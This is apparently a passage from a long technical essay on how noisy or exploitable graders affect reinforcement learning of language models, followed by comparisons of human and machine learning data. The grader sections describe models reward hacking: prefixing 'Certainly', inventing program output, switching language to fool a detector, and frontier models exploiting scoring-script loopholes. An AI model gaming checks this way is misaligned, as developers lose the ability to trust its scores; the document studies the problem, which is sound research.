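The earlier count of bits assumed a grader that never errs. Suppose instead that it reverses the true verdict at random 20 percent of the time. The errors add H(0.2) = 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so a verdict carries at most

1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits

about whether the attempt really succeeded. A learner needs about 3.6 times as many verdicts to get the same amount of information.

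That figure applies when half of all attempts truly succeed, and the grader's errors slow learning more when success is rare. The grader passes a share q = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of attempts, where p is the true pass rate, and each verdict provides H(q) − H(0.2) bits. If p is 1 percent, the grader passes 20.6 percent of attempts, and about 96 percent of those passes are mistakes.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how many training steps a grader's errors add. It defines J as the share of correct attempts that the grader passes minus the share of wrong attempts it passes. A perfect grader has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and the grader in the example has a J of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the paper's simplest model of training, wrong answers disappear at a speed proportional to J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) is the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts and q is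 the share of all attempts it passes. Errors slow training by lowering J, and when true success is rare they also raise σ. The table applies both methods to a grader that errs 20 percent of the time.

| True pass rate | Bits per verdict, no errors | Bits per verdict, 20% errors | Verdicts needed, by information | Steps needed, by J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 3.6 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
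| 10% | 0.47 | 0.10 | 4.5 times as many | 2.4 times as many |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.012 | 6.8 times as many | 6.8 times as many |

The information count applies to an ideal learner that wastes no information. The step count applies to the group-based RL described earlier, and assumes groups large enough for luck to average out. The two counts needn't agree, and the match in the last row is a coincidence.

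According to the same model, random grading errors change only the speed of learning as long as J is above zero, so training should eventually reach the same accuracy as with a perfect grader. At zero, training has no effect, and below zero it lowers accuracy. Rad and colleagues tested this by training a Qwen model of 3 billion weights on 10,239 Python problems, with five runs at each setting. The untrained model solved 12.8 percent of the test problems at the first try. After two passes through the data with a perfect grader, it solved 20.8 percent. The figure was 18.6 percent with a J of 0.7, 13.4 percent with a J of 0, and 0.16 percent with a J of −0.1. At a J of 0.3, the model reached 16.0 percent with a grader whose only errors were rejecting correct programs, and 14.6 percent with one whose only errors were accepting wrong programs. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the runs were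 too short to show whether the models trained with noisy graders would have caught up.

How the errors cluster also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. When they reversed every verdict in a group of attempts 20 percent of the time, the final score fell by less than 1 point from 89.0, and at 30 percent it fell by about 2. The confidence interval at 20 percent runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so this is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. Reversing single attempts at random did more damage. At an error rate of 10 percent, it lowered the best score from 90.0 to 86.4, compared with 89.1 for whole groups, though the single-attempt result comes from only two runs. A likely reason is that reversing a whole group never gives equally good attempts different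 verdicts. If all the attempts in a group are correct and the grader wrongly fails one, training pushes the model away from a correct attempt.

In other studies, the losses vary widely. In *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi describe a Qwen model that rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark even though the grader reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of the questions. With an error-free grader, it reached 75.9 percent. A Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30 percent of the verdicts were reversed. In another study, with a fixed amount of training and a penalty for moving far from the starting model, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

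In one result that seems to contradict the theory, a Qwen model built for mathematics gained 21.4 points on the same benchmark from random rewards, compared with 29.1 points from correct ones. Random rewards carry no information about the task, so something else must have caused the gain. Gupta and Joshi list three possible explanations: a detail of the training procedure may have amplified habits the model already had, the model may have seen the test problems in pretraining, or strong models may improve under almost any such training. Llama models gained little or got worse. Since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, much of the evidence that RL tolerates noise may not apply to other models.

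If the developers know how often the grader errs, they can correct for it. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace each verdict r, which is 1 or 0, with

(r − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1),

where ρ0 is the chance that the grader passes a wrong attempt and ρ1 the chance that it fails a correct one. When both are 20 percent, a pass counts as 1.33 and a failure as −0.33, and the average for a truly correct attempt is 0.8 × 1.33 − 0.2 × 0.33 = 1, as it should be. The correction makes the scores right on average but doesn't restore the lost information. It also spreads the scores more widely, and the spread becomes very large as J approaches zero, so the model still needs more attempts than it would with a reliable grader.

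### Errors that repeat

Repeated grading can remove random errors. If five independent graders each err 20 percent of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 5.8 percent of the time. But if all the graders share the same fault, the majority repeats it, however many graders there are. A learner that gets more data from a systematically wrong grader learns the wrong goal more thoroughly.

The simplest loose proxy is a wrong answer key. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) re-examined claims that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. The keys were a Qwen model's own wrong answers, but 16.4 percent of them were unusable as wrong answers, mostly because the problem had more than one valid answer or the checker had missed an equivalent form. With those removed, the model scored 9 points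 lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than after training on correct keys, and no better than a model rewarded merely for putting an answer in a box. Yet its average reward during training was 149 percent higher than with correct keys, because the wrong keys matched mistakes it already tended to make.

Zhu and Kang also measured the effect of ordinary human mistakes. They took 600 examples from a popular set of database questions, found errors in 372 of them, and corrected those by hand. Five models trained on the original version were 5 to 12 percent less accurate than the same models trained on the corrected one. Both versions had the same number of examples, so the comparison cleanly measures the effect of the errors. It doesn't show how many more uncorrected examples would make up the difference, or whether any number would.

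Some models learn wrong answer keys faster than others. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports experiments in which the wrong keys were each model's own most common mistakes. With up to 30 percent of the keys wrong, most models did nearly as well as with correct keys. Qwen models tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics and science, but on problems about graphs they got worse at 50 percent, as Llama did. Llama fitted the wrong keys almost as quickly as the right ones, which suggests that it was memorising answers.

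A grader that passes any answer with a certain feature is more dangerous than a wrong answer in the key, which affects only one question, because the model can learn to produce that feature everywhere. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could check every answer. They trained two small open models with a grader that was perfect except for one planted fault, which was to pass any answer containing "Certainly" in one version and "python" in another. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 85.6 percent with no fault, 64.3 percent with "Certainly" and 0.6 percent with "python".

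The two words led to different habits. With "Certainly", the model put the word at the start and still did the arithmetic mostly correctly. Learning then stalled because nearly every attempt passed, so the scores could no longer be used to tell good attempts from bad ones. With "python", the model wrote something that looked like a program and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure the difference by averaging how far the true scores of attempts containing a feature lie above or below the group's mean. Common features with a negative average caused collapse, while those with a positive average caused learning to level off too low. Rare features with a negative average usually died out before the model could exploit them.

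The grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to these outcomes. Accuracy leveled off with a grader that accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct value. A grader that accepted near misses on only one side made fewer errors at first but led to a worse result, apparently because it taught the model to aim too high or too low. A grader that rejected every correct answer written in English had an initial error rate near 100 percent on correct answers, but the models still learned. The Qwen model switched to Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector.

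Egashira and colleagues then tested how much reliable grading was needed to restore learning. Where learning had levelled off, using a perfect grader on one step in ten was mostly enough. Where it had collapsed, they needed the perfect grader on every second step. Even with the perfect grader, the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. These figures are the closest this research comes to measuring how much accurate grading is needed to make up for low fidelity, though they come from a single task with planted faults.

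### Graders in actual use

Real graders make both kinds of error. In one comparison described by Gupta and Joshi, a rule-based mathematics checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model grading the same task rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50. If the errors were random, training would work with either grader but take longer with the second. But models can often find the answers that a language-model grader wrongly accepts. In one training run, 94 percent of the outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the grader accepted. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed on a set of mathematics problems, mostly into empty answers.

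A better grader can prevent much of this. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 70.4 with a grader of 4 billion weights and 87.1 with one of 30 billion, compared with 90.0 with the real tests. They ran each setting once, and the two graders differed in the kinds of errors they made as well as the number.

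Some faults do little harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines faults already in the unit tests for the same set of Python problems, rather than planting new ones. The tests accept some wrong programs, which inflated the training score by 8.4 points. Accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.2, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. The model evidently found no general way to pass the tests with wrong programs. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the whole literature that whether a model can find a grading error and trigger it repeatedly matters more than how often the error occurs.

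Nearly all of these experiments used models with fewer than about 32 billion weights, so they can't establish how the largest models behave. But Gupta and Joshi also describe an audit of 13 frontier models on tasks that involve using software tools and are marked by a script. The models exploited faults in the scripts at rates between 0 and 22.3 percent. Closing the loopholes cut exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the models completed as many tasks as before. So leading models, too, can score well without completing the task. The audit tested finished models, so it can't show how much training data produced the exploits or how much would remove them.

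### When more training makes things worse

Researchers studied a gradual version of the problem before RL with checkable answers became common. Earlier chat models learned from a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao and colleagues tested the effects of training too hard against such a network. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been expensive, so they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgments, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked the gold score during training.

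The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For RL, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where d measures how far the model's outputs have moved from where they started (it is the square root of a standard measure called KL divergence), and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and any training beyond that point makes the model worse by the gold standard. In terms of the definition of sample efficiency as 1/S, a level of performance above the peak has no S at all, because no number of further attempts will reach it by that route.

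Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models, and those trained on more comparisons, moved the peak and allowed more useful optimisation. But as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, they gave no explicit law for the amount of comparison data, so a developer can't use their results to work out how many extra human judgments would support a given amount of further training.

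The pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the same rise and fall in RL more generally. It also cites a proof that no non-trivial proxy can be guaranteed safe from hacking in every case. A developer can still stop training before the peak if somebody checks performance on the true goal often enough. Those checks are samples too, and a count that includes only the proxy's evaluations misses them.

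### Proxies that save experience

A proxy can also reduce the experience a learner needs. Suppose a learner starts at the closed end of a 100-step corridor, with a reward only at the other end. If it wanders at random, it takes 10,000 moves on average to reach the reward for the first time, and until then it learns nothing. If it also gets a point for every step forward and loses one for every step back, it learns the right direction from its first few moves.

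The lost point for stepping back is essential. Without it, the learner could collect points for ever by shuffling to and fro. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out the general rule in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the learner receives the bonus

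F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Along any path the intermediate terms cancel, leaving only the potentials at the two ends. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total bonus is −Φ of the starting state, whatever route the learner took. The bonus therefore can't change which behaviour is best, though a bad guess at Φ can slow learning down.

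This method, called potential-based shaping, makes the signal more frequent without lowering its fidelity. It saves samples by using knowledge the designer already has, such as where the reward is in the corridor. For a task such as writing a good research paper, nobody can say reliably how promising a half-finished draft is, and a model trained to estimate this is another grader with faults. The guarantee also covers only the best possible behaviour, not whatever behaviour a learner has reached when its training budget runs out.

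A learner with limited time or ability can do better with a reward that differs from the true goal. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto showed this with simulated animals in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They searched through many possible reward functions for the one that led an animal to eat most over its life. In one world, boxes stayed empty for the first half of the animal's life and held food in the second. The best reward function rewarded the animal for opening boxes as well as for eating, so it had already learned to open them when the food appeared. An animal rewarded only for eating would have had no reason to practise. However, the search itself used a great many simulated lives, which aren't counted in any one animal's lifetime total.

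Curiosity rewards apply a similar idea to games where points are rare. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player must make a long series of correct moves before scoring anything, and DQN scored nothing. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), Yuri Burda, Harrison Edwards and colleagues gave a program an extra reward for reaching screens unlike those it had seen before. It scored about 8,000 points, against about 4,750 for an average human player, but needed about 2 billion frames, or more than a year of continuous play. The extra reward made the game learnable, but the program was still far less efficient than a person. Curiosity rewards can also mislead. A program rewarded for whatever it fails to predict may stop in front of a screen of random static, since static never becomes predictable.

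Next-token prediction, the objective used in pretraining, is the most successful loose proxy. If Millidge is right about how closely each stage's objective matches what we want the model to learn, it is a looser proxy than the reward in RL, and the usual complaint that RL has the looser proxy is backwards. But his argument assumes that the reward is correctly specified, and the experiments with faulty graders show how much depends on that assumption.

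The training signals in the two stages are also loose in different ways. Most of what a model learns from predicting text is irrelevant to any one task, so it needs more data, but it can't make the text easier to predict by changing it. In RL, the model produces the attempts that are graded, so it can drift towards those the grader misjudges. A signal that the model can exploit in this way may not require extra data at first, but may later make further data harmful.

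### Whether people learn from better proxies

People also learn from loose proxies. Sweetness is an inherited proxy for energy in food, but artificial sweeteners taste sweet and supply little or no energy. Praise is frequent but often reflects kindness more than quality. School marks are rarer and usually more accurate, but a student can raise them by memorising past papers without understanding the subject. So machines' use of loose proxies can't by itself explain why they need more experience than people.

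People may get something different from the proxy, however. Suppose a student hands in 40 essays a year and each receives one of five grades. Even if all five grades were equally likely, the marks would carry only 40 × log2 5, or about 93 bits. The student learns most of the subject from books, examples and comments, and the marks mainly affect where the student puts effort. A language model in ordinary RL has no such source of information besides the reward.

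People can also question the proxy. Elicit gives the example of a new product feature that few customers use. A person would ask whether the idea, the design or the software was at fault, and would use earlier customer tests to rule some of these out. They would then also learn from the failure which conclusions not to draw. The example illustrates human learning but doesn't measure it, and managers do sometimes draw the wrong lesson from a failed launch.

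The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone puts more weight on the rewards. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh, he suggested that evolution equipped the brain with many specific reward functions and training signals, and that AI researchers have neglected these while using very simple objectives such as next-token prediction. He draws on Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns and an older part that steers it with inborn reactions. For example, the older part might react to something small and scuttling. The other part learns to predict that reaction, and eventually produces it just from hearing the words "there's a spider on your back". One inherited signal would then teach a person about many situations that our ancestors never encountered. A set of reward functions might also be compact enough to fit in the genome, which is far too small to list the brain's connections.

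The experiments by Singh, Lewis and Barto support the principle that a well-chosen reward can speed up learning within a lifetime, but they don't show that human rewards are responsible for human efficiency. A reward determines what a learner tries to achieve, and two learners with the same reward can need very different amounts of experience if one generalises better. Inherited drives are most convincing as an explanation of how people learn about things that mattered to our ancestors, such as food, danger and other people. Learning algebra or driving is harder to explain this way, unless it is mainly driven by curiosity and the wish for approval, which are much less specific signals than the ones Marblestone has in mind. Nobody has yet built a program with a comparable set of rewards and shown that it learns new tasks from as little experience as a person needs.

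## What a human learner already has

How much experience a person needs depends on what we count as experience. Words are the easiest to count, and counting them gives the most striking ratios between people and machines.

### Counting words

Dwarkesh assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Eighteen years at 15 waking hours a day come to about 98,600 hours, or roughly 200 million words by adulthood. A training collection of 40 trillion tokens, like the one for Llama 4 Scout, is 200,000 times as large, and one of 200 trillion tokens would be a million times as large. Dwarkesh calls the gap close to a million fold, which is right only near the upper part of his range of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Both ratios treat a token as a word. At three-quarters of a word per token, they fall to 150,000 and 750,000.

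Recordings support the human figure fairly well. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded American children at home for most of their first thousand days. In stretches of continuous speech, the typical household produced about 3,500 words an hour, and they assumed eight hours of such speech a day from age 14 months. That makes about 10 million words a year, or 185 million over 18 years. Gilkerson and colleagues (2017), who used recorders worn by young children, found only a few million adult words a year, which would more than halve the total. But an error of two or three times is small compared with a ratio of 200,000.

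The choice of training collection matters much more. A model trained on forty trillion tokens learns law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which is more than any adult knows. Sample efficiency compares learners at the same level of skill, so a comparison about English should use the smallest collection that produces English as good as the person's. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, could write grammatical paragraphs after training on 40 gigabytes of web pages. At six bytes per word, that is nearly 7 billion words, or about 33 times what an adult has encountered. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few sentences, so the true ratio for adult English is higher than 33, though it may still be far below 200,000.

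In *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), the Stanford cognitive scientist Michael Frank says that toddlers begin to produce sentences after about 10 to 30 million words. GPT-2's training text was roughly 200 to 700 times larger. Frank adds that training GPT-2 on 30 million words gives "a nonsense generator; you don't get a kid". But he is describing an old model trained in an ordinary way, and other researchers have tried to do better with the same amount of text.

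### Training a model on a child's share

BabyLM, an annual research competition, limits entrants to training their language models on 10 million or 100 million words, drawn from speech to children and other text. The larger limit is roughly the number of words a child has encountered by age 13. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023), Warstadt and colleagues report that the winning models outperformed some that had trained on trillions of words. Many other entrants arranged the text from easy to hard, but most gained little. This is evidence against the idea that children learn quickly because adults feed them language in a helpful order.

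The winner in 2024 was GPT-BERT, which learns both by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden ones (Charpentier and Samuel, *GPT or BERT: Why Not Both?*, 2024). After training on 100 million words, it scored 86 percent on BLiMP, a test of choosing the grammatical sentence from two nearly identical ones. An individual person agrees with the expected answer about 89 percent of the time. On EWoK, a test of choosing which of two statements makes sense given what has just happened, it scored 58 percent. Guessing gives 50 percent, and people score about 95.

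So a model trained on about as many words as a child encounters can learn most of the grammar in this test, but very little of the everyday knowledge. A single ratio for "language" obscures this difference, because it averages almost no gap in grammar with an enormous gap in everyday knowledge.

Entrants in the BabyLM competition trained their models on the same text many times. Hu and colleagues found in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) that scores rose with the amount of computation, and in 2025 the organisers capped training at ten passes through the text. Repeating the text provides no new experience, so it doesn't increase the number of samples, but entrants gained some of their sample efficiency by using more computation.

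The mixture of text in BabyLM also differs from what a small child hears. *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) is based on transcribed recordings from cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. The researchers trained separate models on each family's transcripts, on mixtures of families, and on all the transcripts together. The table gives results for a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, averaged over five runs. Zorro is a grammar test that uses a small vocabulary. Guessing scores 50 on both tests.

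| Training text | Tokens | Grammar (Zorro) | World knowledge (EWoK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family (average of 20) | 142,094 | 55.2 | 50.2 |
| The family with the most text | 725,600 | 58.1 | 50.1 |
| A mixture of 20 families, same size | 734,234 | 56.6 | 50.3 |
| All the text from 20 families | 2,841,873 | 67.1 | 50.1 |

The models' grammar improved with more text, while their world knowledge stayed at chance. Mixing text from different families made no clear difference when the total amount stayed the same. Feng and colleagues found that the amount of text did not fully explain the differences between families. The range of vocabulary and how speakers responded to each other helped predict which family's talk produced a better model. Studies of how children learn also find that both matter.

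These totals are small, though. At the rate in the Princeton recordings, 2.8 million words is about 100 days of listening, so the poor scores are weak evidence of what a model could learn from three years of the same talk. Researchers can't easily test this, because the main public archive of conversations with children has only about 29 million words of English. The transcripts also leave out everything the child was looking at, so a model given "put it in there" has no information about what "it" was.

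MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes an earlier experiment that included some visual input. Researchers at New York University trained a model on 61 hours of video from a camera worn by an Australian child named Sam between the ages of six months and two years. They paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances. Training made the model's internal representations of a frame and a phrase more similar when the two had occurred at the same moment, and less similar when they had not. Many pairs were misleading, as when a parent said "You like the string" while Sam was looking at a shape sorter.

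The model nevertheless learned to match words to objects. Vong, Lake and colleagues report that it chose the right picture out of four about 62 percent of the time on 22 everyday words, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The video covered about 1 percent of Sam's waking hours. A learner can evidently pick up some word meanings from very little experience if it sees the objects as well as hearing their names. But matching words to pictures is much simpler than speaking, and the 22 words all named visible things, which are the easiest kind to learn this way.

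### The First 1,000 Days

The Princeton project had far denser recordings. Raviv and colleagues placed cameras and microphones in 15 homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, and have so far modelled eight of the children. Each child's transcripts contain between 6 and 27 million words. The household recordings were full of echoes and background noise, so the team used a speech synthesizer to turn the transcripts into clean speech in eight adult female voices, one matched to the child's mother. They therefore trained the models on the words each child had heard, in the same order, but without the original voices.

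Each model began with random weights and had no information about English sounds or words. One part learned to sort the sound into 512 kinds of unit, each lasting at least a fiftieth of a second. A second part learned to predict the next unit from those before it. The model went through the child's life one day at a time. At the end of each day, it replayed speech from earlier days, with recent days more likely to be chosen, to imitate how sleeping brains appear to replay the day's events.

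By 12 to 15 months of simulated life, the models could distinguish an average of 37.5 of the 39 speech sounds in the test. They also learned the words on a standard checklist at close to the children's pace. Raviv and colleagues compared the ages at which each child and its model had learned 10 percent of the list, 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent, and found an average difference of 22 days.

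That similarity in timing is partly built in, because the team adjusted three settings separately for each child, using the child's own vocabulary record. For example, they chose how often the weights changed so that the model would reach about 100,000 updates at the age when the child understood 50 words. They also timed the word-predicting part to the age at which the child knew half the list. The settings couldn't supply the sounds and words themselves, which the model had to find in the speech.

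The experiment also measured word knowledge differently for the two learners. It counted a word as known when a parent reported that the child understood it, or when the model had confidently predicted its sequence of sounds 15 times. The model could therefore meet this criterion for "dog" without connecting the word to an animal. The experiment, reported in a preprint, shows that what a child hears contains enough regularity for a general learning program to discover speech sounds and the sound patterns of words. It did not cover meaning, grammar or conversation.

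For the child the team calls Coral, a single pass through each day's speech taught the model almost nothing, and it needed 25 to 30 exposures. When the team cut the daily speech to 30 percent, the model learned only 80 of the 649 checklist words in two years, and at 10 percent it learned none. Raviv and colleagues conclude that learning needs very dense input. But under their procedure, fewer hours of speech also mean fewer updates to the weights, so the model may have failed because it had too few updates rather than too little speech. Replaying the smaller collection more times would distinguish the two explanations.

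### Counting everything the senses deliver

Children take in more than words, and if their other sensory input is counted, they can receive more data than a language model. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made the best-known estimate in a 2024 lecture at Harvard. He assumed that 2 million optic-nerve fibres each carry 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. That comes to 1.15 petabytes, about 57 times the size of a language model's training text of 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each.

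The rate per fibre is probably too high. Koch and colleagues, in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain* (2006), recorded the cells that send signals down the optic nerve in guinea pigs, and estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits a second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, an eighth of LeCun's figure. The two eyes also see mostly the same scene. If the second eye adds a fifth, the total is 12 million bits a second, and over 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12,

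1.2 × 10^7 × 2 × 10^8 = 2.4 × 10^15 bits.

Text collections have since grown to 40 trillion tokens. At about 4 bits of information per token, that is 1.6 × 10^14 bits, so the 12-year-old's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much. If we instead count the 16 bits it takes to store each token, the ratio drops to about 4.

Both figures describe one point between the world and the child's actions. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology compared two other points in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025). They estimate that the senses gather about 10^9 bits a second, while human behaviour runs at about 10. A fast typist, for example, makes ten keystrokes a second, and each letter conveys only about 1 bit because English is so predictable. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of about 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements it is in, which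 takes 65 bits. The best solvers do this in about five and a half seconds, or roughly 12 bits a second.

The table applies each rate to the same 200 million seconds. The rate for words is 2,000 an hour, at the same 4 bits per token.

| What we count | Bits per second | Total by age 12 | Compared with 40 trillion tokens of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals at the sense organs | 10^9 | 2 × 10^17 | 1,250 times as much |
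| Optic nerves, at LeCun's rate | 1.6 × 10^8 | 3.2 × 10^16 | 200 times as much |
| Optic nerves, at the measured rate | 1.2 × 10^7 | 2.4 × 10^15 | 15 times as much |
| Behaviour | 10 | 2 × 10^9 | 1/80,000 as much |
| Words heard and read | 3 | 6 × 10^8 | 1/270,000 as much |

The first and last rows differ by a factor of more than 300 million, and neither is a good measure of what a child learns from. Counting all the light that reaches the eye overstates it, because most of that light repeats what arrived a moment before. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bits and learns almost nothing. The behavioural rate understates it, because it measures only what a person can do with information immediately. Someone walking through a new town may later remember much of it without having acted on any of it.

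Dwarkesh prefers an intermediate count, which puts a person's total experience across all the senses at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Spread over 98,600 waking hours, 100 billion tokens is about 280 a second. At 4 bits per token, that is roughly one ten-thousandth of the measured output of the retina, so he is assuming that nearly everything the eye sends is redundant. He may be right, but this is a guess about compression, and the comparison with the text collection depends on it. By his figure, the collection is hundreds or thousands of times larger than a person's experience, while by the retinal figure it is smaller.

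A fair count should also include the images and video that developers use for training. People upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour, which is the amount of visual experience LeCun attributes to a four-year-old. If language models just needed more visual data, developers could have supplied it long ago. But children choose where to look, pick things up to see what happens, and ask about what they don't understand, none of which is possible with a recording of someone else's life.

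### People who see and hear less

People born blind receive almost no visual data, yet they have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Dwarkesh takes this as evidence that people's intelligence doesn't come from the billions of sensory tokens they receive. Rough estimates suggest that vision supplies 99 percent of the data the senses send to the brain. If so, a 12-year-old who has never seen anything has received about 2.4 × 10^13 bits through the other senses, a hundredth of the total for a sighted child. That is about a seventh as much information as the text collection contains, while a sighted child has received 15 times as much as the collection.

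Dwarkesh extends the argument to deaf people who communicate by signing and reading, and who he says take in far fewer than 200 million words. For them, how much language they get may matter less than when they get it. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some get no full language, signed or spoken, in their first years. Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi, in *Linguistic Ability and Early Language Exposure* (2002), found that in languages learned later, deaf adults who had missed early language did worse than those who had had it.

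Deafblindness is the extreme case of limited sensory input. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, began learning language at six through finger-spelling in her palm, and graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904. Touch carries far less information than vision, and finger-spelling is slow. However, Keller had 19 months of ordinary experience before she lost her sight and hearing, and she later had a full-time teacher.

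These cases show that people don't need most of the sensory stream, so its size is a poor explanation of human efficiency. The stream can still help those who have it. Because the senses overlap, a blind child can learn by touch that objects have edges, stay where people put them, and fall when dropped, but a sighted child learns the same things sooner by looking. The people in these examples could also move about, handle objects and deal with other people. A learner with text alone can do none of this, so the evidence from blindness is compatible with the poor EWoK scores of models trained on about as many words as a child encounters.

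### Evolution as pretraining

If a child's own experience can't explain such fast learning, the experience of the child's ancestors might. On this view, evolution did for people what pretraining does for a language model. Over hundreds of millions of years, animals whose brains suited the world left more offspring, so a newborn's brain is far from a randomly initialized network. If so, an untrained network would be a poor comparison for a child, because it lacks this inherited head start.

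Dwarkesh objects that the genome is too small. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 to 2 percent codes for proteins, while frontier models take up terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says. It has about 3 billion letters, but each is one of only four and so needs 2 bits instead of a byte, which makes the total about 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion weights, Dwarkesh's rough figure for the frontier, would take up 5 terabytes at one byte per weight, over 6,000 times as much. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and storing even one bit for each would take 12.5 terabytes, so the genome can't list their strengths one by one.

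A genome can specify the layout of the brain, the rules by which connections change with experience, and the inborn rewards that Marblestone emphasises. Dwarkesh accepts this, and thinks that evolution found something like the settings and objectives of a training run, while the training itself still happens within a lifetime. On this view, evolution differs from pretraining because it doesn't fill the learner with particular knowledge. But it still explains why people need fewer examples, since a well-chosen layout and learning rule make a learner more efficient.

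Genes can also store some finished skills in compressed form. A foal stands and walks within hours of birth, before it has had much practice. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea on artificial networks in *Encoding Innate Ability through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024). They trained a small network, which stood in for the genome, to generate the weights of a larger one. The small network was several orders of magnitude smaller than the large one, yet the large network could perform nearly as well as a fully trained one before it had seen any data of its own. On harder problems, the compression also helped it learn new tasks. The result shows that a network several thousand times smaller than another can still encode much of what the larger one needs, but these networks did fairly simple jobs such as recognising images, and a frontier model might not compress as well.

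It is easier to set firm limits on what people inherit than on how much. A child adopted at birth learns the new family's language as easily as any other child there, so genes can't store English. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have prepared the brain specifically for it, and cars are newer still. Whatever people inherit that helps with these tasks must therefore be general.

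There is good evidence that people inherit general ways of learning that shape language. Deaf children who came together in new schools in Nicaragua from the late 1970s had no shared sign language to copy, but they created one within a few cohorts. *Children Creating Core Properties of Language* (Senghas, Kita and Özyürek, 2004) found that younger pupils broke events into separate signs and combined them in sequence, whereas the gestures of hearing adults expressed everything at once. The children produced more structure than they had received, so some of it came from the way they learned.

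A comparison of how finished brains and machines learn can leave evolution's experience out of the human total, but an estimate of how much experience it took to produce a human learner has to include it. That adds countless animal lives, and people then look extremely inefficient. Training totals for current models have a similar omission, because researchers spent decades trying network designs and training methods and keeping those that worked, and nobody adds the data from the abandoned experiments.

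### Taking priors away

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) tested how much people's existing knowledge helps them play a video game. The researchers built a simple platform game in which a player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and monsters, and fetches a key to open a door. Most people can tell all this at a glance. The researchers then changed the game's appearance, but not its rules, to make that knowledge useless.

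Some versions of the game replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks, so nothing looked like a key or a monster. Others added blocks that did nothing, or filled the background with textures that hid which surfaces the player could stand on. Another made things that worked the same way look different, and another turned the whole game on its side, so that things no longer fell towards the bottom of the screen. Most of these changes slowed people considerably. Hiding the main visual cues together raised the average time to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20. Players wandered almost at random, and many said they had resorted to memorising where they died.

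A reinforcement-learning program with curiosity-driven exploration showed a different pattern on a smaller game. Hiding the meaning of objects made little difference, because the program had no prior knowledge that keys open doors. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike.

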